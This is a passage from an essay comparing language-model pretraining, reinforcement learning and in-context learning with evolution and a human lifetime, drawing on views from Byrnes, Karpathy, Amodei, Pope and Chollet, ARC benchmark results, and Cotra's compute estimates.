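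The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), use the comparison to defend innate grammar. They argue that if training is a kind of evolution, a model's good grammar doesn't show that children can learn grammar without inherited help. They predict that a trained model will learn an unfamiliar human language from little data, as people do, but struggle with an invented one that breaks the rules human languages share. Some evidence supports the first prediction. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. By Google's account, the model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit of such a book came from its example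 sentences rather than its explanations.

The amounts of text look comparable too, but natural selection kept hardly anything from the words our ancestors heard. Grimmer imagines an unbroken line of parents and children that heard 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, a total of 730 billion words. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on about 33 times as many. A hundred thousand years is about 5,000 generations, and selection could have stored only 375 kilobytes in that time, even at the generous limit of 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues calculated.

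### The genome as a program

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposed a different analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code for training and running a model, a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Engineers wrote the code, so evolution has no counterpart in the machine.

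Byrnes expects engineers to go on designing learning methods themselves, because automated search works best for programs that need little computation and are too complicated to design by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. A single run of a learning method may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and its principles are simple enough to design by hand. He also thinks a general intelligence would have to keep changing its own network while it worked on a problem. Otherwise it couldn't build on what it had worked out a few minutes earlier.

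If he is right, the amount of text that models need is a real weakness, and a better learning method might remove it.

### Somewhere in between

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, holds a looser version of the evolution view. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that pretraining is "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. But he doesn't think it produces anything like an animal. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built that ability in, whereas a language model imitates documents, so he calls such models ghosts. Patel objected that evolution gives us a way to find knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining provides both. He thinks the knowledge may even hold models back, and would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive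 core" for solving problems.

In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and a person's learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He accepts that models need far more data than people and calls this a puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter.

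The table compares the processes directly.

| Process | Where it stores information | Feedback | What the next learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A genome of at most 775 megabytes | Number of offspring | The genome |
| A human lifetime | About 10¹⁴ synapses | Errors, rewards and other people, all day long | Whatever culture passes on |
| Pretraining | Billions or trillions of weights | A correction for every word | An exact copy of the weights |
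| Reinforcement learning | The same weights | A score for each attempt | An exact copy of the weights |
| In-context learning | Temporary working memory | Whatever appears in the prompt | Nothing, unless someone saves it |

Pretraining resembles evolution mainly in that it comes first and produces something that learns quickly. The information it stores is closer to what a person learns in a lifetime. The 70 billion weights of one version of Meta's Llama 3 take up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times the capacity of the human genome, and they encode facts that no baby is born with. Buckman concedes this point. The feedback in pretraining is also closer to what a person gets in a lifetime, because it arrives continually instead of once per generation.

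In-context learning is a poor match for a lifetime of learning, though, because a prompt of a million tokens holds only about as many words as a child hears in five weeks. Patel points out that Llama 3 stores only about 0.07 bits from each token of its training text, while its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token of a prompt. This comparison exaggerates the difference. A token is one of about 128,000 possibilities, so it can't carry more than 17 bits, and most of the 320 kilobytes must be the results of the model's processing. But the comparison helps explain why models use a chapter in the prompt so much better than one in their training data.

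Amodei's and Karpathy's versions therefore fit the facts best, but they predict less, because many different results would count as lying in between.

### Culture and the human take-off

None of these matches includes culture, although pretraining text consists almost entirely of it. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that leaving culture out leads some people to wrongly expect pretraining to create a fast learner inside the model that soon far outpaces pretraining. They expect a jump like the one in human abilities, which rose sharply in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

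Pope attributes the human take-off to people passing on what they had learned. Other animals learn all their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Suppose a brain makes two changes a second over a 20-year generation, for a total of about 1.2 billion. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of the benefit of these changes, and each change achieves at least as much as a generation of natural selection, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. Both assumptions are guesses, but even if the result is a thousand times too high, culture still advances a hundred times as fast.

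He expects no such jump in AI, because developers have never thrown away most of what their systems learn. They put nearly all their computation into one large model and keep the weights. AI could still progress very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research or collecting their own data.

This argument is convincing about weights, but less so about in-context learning. Anything useful that a model learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. Saving notes for later models to read is already a simple form of culture. If Pope is right about people, better ways of saving and sharing such notes might speed up progress a good deal.

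### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, proposed a definition of intelligence in 2019 that avoids part of this dispute. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can buy almost any skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defines it as how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over many tasks, of

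difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

A task is more difficult the less its solution resembles anything the system has practised. Priors are the relevant information the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it gained afterwards. If two programs learn an equally unfamiliar game equally well, but one used 1,000 bits of relevant information and the other used 200, the second is five times as intelligent by this measure.

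The formula adds priors and experience together in its denominator, so it makes no difference whether we count pretraining as a model's evolution or its childhood. Untrained insight in the strict sense would make the denominator zero, which is impossible because every learner needs a prior.

Nobody knows how to calculate these quantities for a language model, so researchers use ARC puzzles to approximate them. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Each test puzzle has a rule that the solver should not have seen before.

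Scores have risen very quickly. The best of 1,455 teams solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, and three other teams passed 85 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The ARC-AGI-3 games are closer to Chollet's definition, because a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and 7.78 per cent in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements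 and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

These scores depend heavily on what information the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup it keeps only the notes it writes, while an adapter from the model's provider also preserves its reasoning.

| Model | Standard setup | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
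| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

OpenAI had found the same effect in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 model scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of dropping them.

Byrnes was right that an amnesiac can't get far, but an agent can also remember by keeping notes, without changing its network's weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. Its agents tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out. This favours Buckman's match over Byrnes's, at least for small games. Mastering a branch of physics takes years, and nobody has shown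 that notes are enough for that.

ARC-AGI-3 also counts only the actions taken during a game. It shows that a pretrained model can learn a new game as efficiently as a person, who also brings a lifetime of experience, but it does not measure how much prior experience either needed. The models may therefore still be well behind by Chollet's full definition. The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal says will test for genuinely new ideas.

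### How much computation evolution used

Whether training is compared to evolution or to a single lifetime has also affected forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many elementary arithmetic operations it might take to train a machine that could transform the economy. Two of her reference points came from biology.

For a lifetime, she assumed that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and learn a profession:

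10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

For evolution, she added up the work of every nervous system since the first neurons. Most of those animals were tiny. She assumed about 10²¹ of them alive at any time, each doing about 10⁴ operations a second, over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

The second figure is 10¹⁷ times the first. A factor of 10⁷ comes from the longer time, and the remaining 10¹⁰ comes from counting a whole planet of animals instead of one person. The smaller figure covers educating a brain that already exists, while the larger one also includes finding that brain's design.

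Cotra gave most of her weight to estimates between these extremes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty lifetimes, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-4 was useful but far worse than an educated adult at most work, so engineers evidently hadn't found a learning method as good as the brain's. But they also didn't need anything like 10⁴¹ operations to reach the models that solved famous problems in 2026, because they started from the text of human culture and gradient descent improves a network much faster than natural selection does.

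Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) why 10⁴¹ operations isn't a safe upper limit, even though evolution produced intelligence with that many. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one habitable planet in a million. Everyone who asks about it lives on one of those planets, so they all find that evolution succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded on every planet. The expected number of operations per success would be 10⁴¹ if evolution always worked, but 10⁴⁷ if it worked once in a million tries.

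Some rules for reasoning about one's own existence avoid this problem by giving more weight to theories with more observers, but philosophers dispute those rules. Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that depends less on our having evolved. Octopuses and crows evolved their intelligence separately from our lineage, and humans could have existed without them. This suggests that evolution can produce considerable intelligence without extraordinary luck. It is much weaker evidence about the last step, from a clever animal to one that does science, because only one lineage on Earth has taken it.

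### The bet on more pretraining

Researchers disagree about what to improve next, and each of the main proposals relies on a different source of human ability.

The simplest approach is to continue pretraining, which amounts to absorbing more culture and absorbing it better. Under the Chinchilla law, this should become steadily harder, because halving the part of the penalty that depends on data takes about twelve times as much text. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its base models predict its internal code. The evaluation organisation METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the penalty had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

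That is strong evidence against the view that pretraining had run its course. Size alone can't easily explain a sudden acceleration, so OpenAI has probably found better methods too. But code is only one kind of text, and a model can lower its penalty without discovering anything. For example, the networks Vafa and colleagues studied predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly without finding Newton's law.

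### The bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can't take machines much beyond what people know. They want systems that act over long periods and learn from measurable results in the world, such as a patient's heart rate or the strength of a new material, rather than from people's opinions of their answers. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues this approach.

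AlphaZero is the best evidence for the bet, and Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning now improves steadily with more training on a wide range of tasks, as pretraining did. The difficulty is that feedback can be slow. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, but a laboratory running one experiment an hour would need about 5,000 years to run that many experiments.

Starting without human knowledge makes this worse. Karpathy worked on an early OpenAI project in which programs learned to use websites by trying keys and mouse clicks. He told Patel that the programs found rewards by chance too rarely to learn anything, and that such systems became practical only when developers built them on language models. Outside games, learning from experience has so far worked best as an addition to human knowledge.

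Patel suggested Sutton might also object that, if models could really learn as people do, developers wouldn't need to build special practice environments to teach them spreadsheets and web browsers. Amodei replied that the aim is to have the model practise so many different things that it generalises to others. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, but its successor did better after learning from a broad sample of the web. ARC-AGI-3 gives Amodei's reply some support, since its games were unfamiliar.

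### The bet on learned priors

A third proposal is to copy what evolution did for the newborn, by using an outer process to find a good starting state or learning rule. Grimmer suggests simulating childhood, where each mistake carries some risk of death. A child's chance of surviving is the product of its chances at every step, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(p₁ × p₂ × … ) = log p₁ + log p₂ + …

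Selection rewards performance throughout childhood, not only at the end, so it favours children who learn fast. Grimmer thinks engineers could select networks by the same rule and use the simulation to find how much should be innate.

McCoy and Griffiths's network, which learned invented languages from a tenth of the usual examples, is the best evidence for this, but its advantage nearly vanished on real English. Pope cites a more discouraging result from image recognition. Researchers had trained a network to adapt quickly to new tasks, but it did just as well when others removed almost all of the adaptation. The outer process had found generally useful features instead of a better way to learn. The computation required is another obstacle, because every trial of a new starting state takes a whole training run.

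People can also write priors into a system by hand. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a solver with no neural network. It uses built-in knowledge of shapes and objects to search for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each, which is remarkable for the price but far below the winning systems.

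### The bet on learning from less

The remaining approach keeps ordinary networks and tries to get more from each example. It matters most to people who share Sutskever's view that humans simply have better machine learning. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, which has no pretraining and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, searching for the shortest description of that puzzle. It solved between 20 and 34 per cent of the original ARC puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half, and it reached 44 per cent. Faisal reports that in 2026 a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for the harder ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winners scored lower on the hidden puzzles, after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial ones.

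These results show that a learner can do a surprising amount with very little data when the subject is narrow. As Vakde notes, every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Language is much broader, and progress in the BabyLM competition has been slow.

### What untrained insight would require

If insight used no information from the past, none of these approaches could produce it, because each one supplies such information or makes better use of it. Developers could only generate ideas at random and test them, which would have almost no chance of finding a long proof.

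A more plausible version of the claim is that people inherit something essential to insight that never gets into writing. If so, more text would not be enough, and developers would need to find the missing priors or give machines enough experience to rediscover what evolution found. Models trained mainly on text should also have stopped improving at problems unlike any they had seen. They have kept improving at such problems in mathematics and in ARC's small games, but no comparable test exists yet for new theories of nature.
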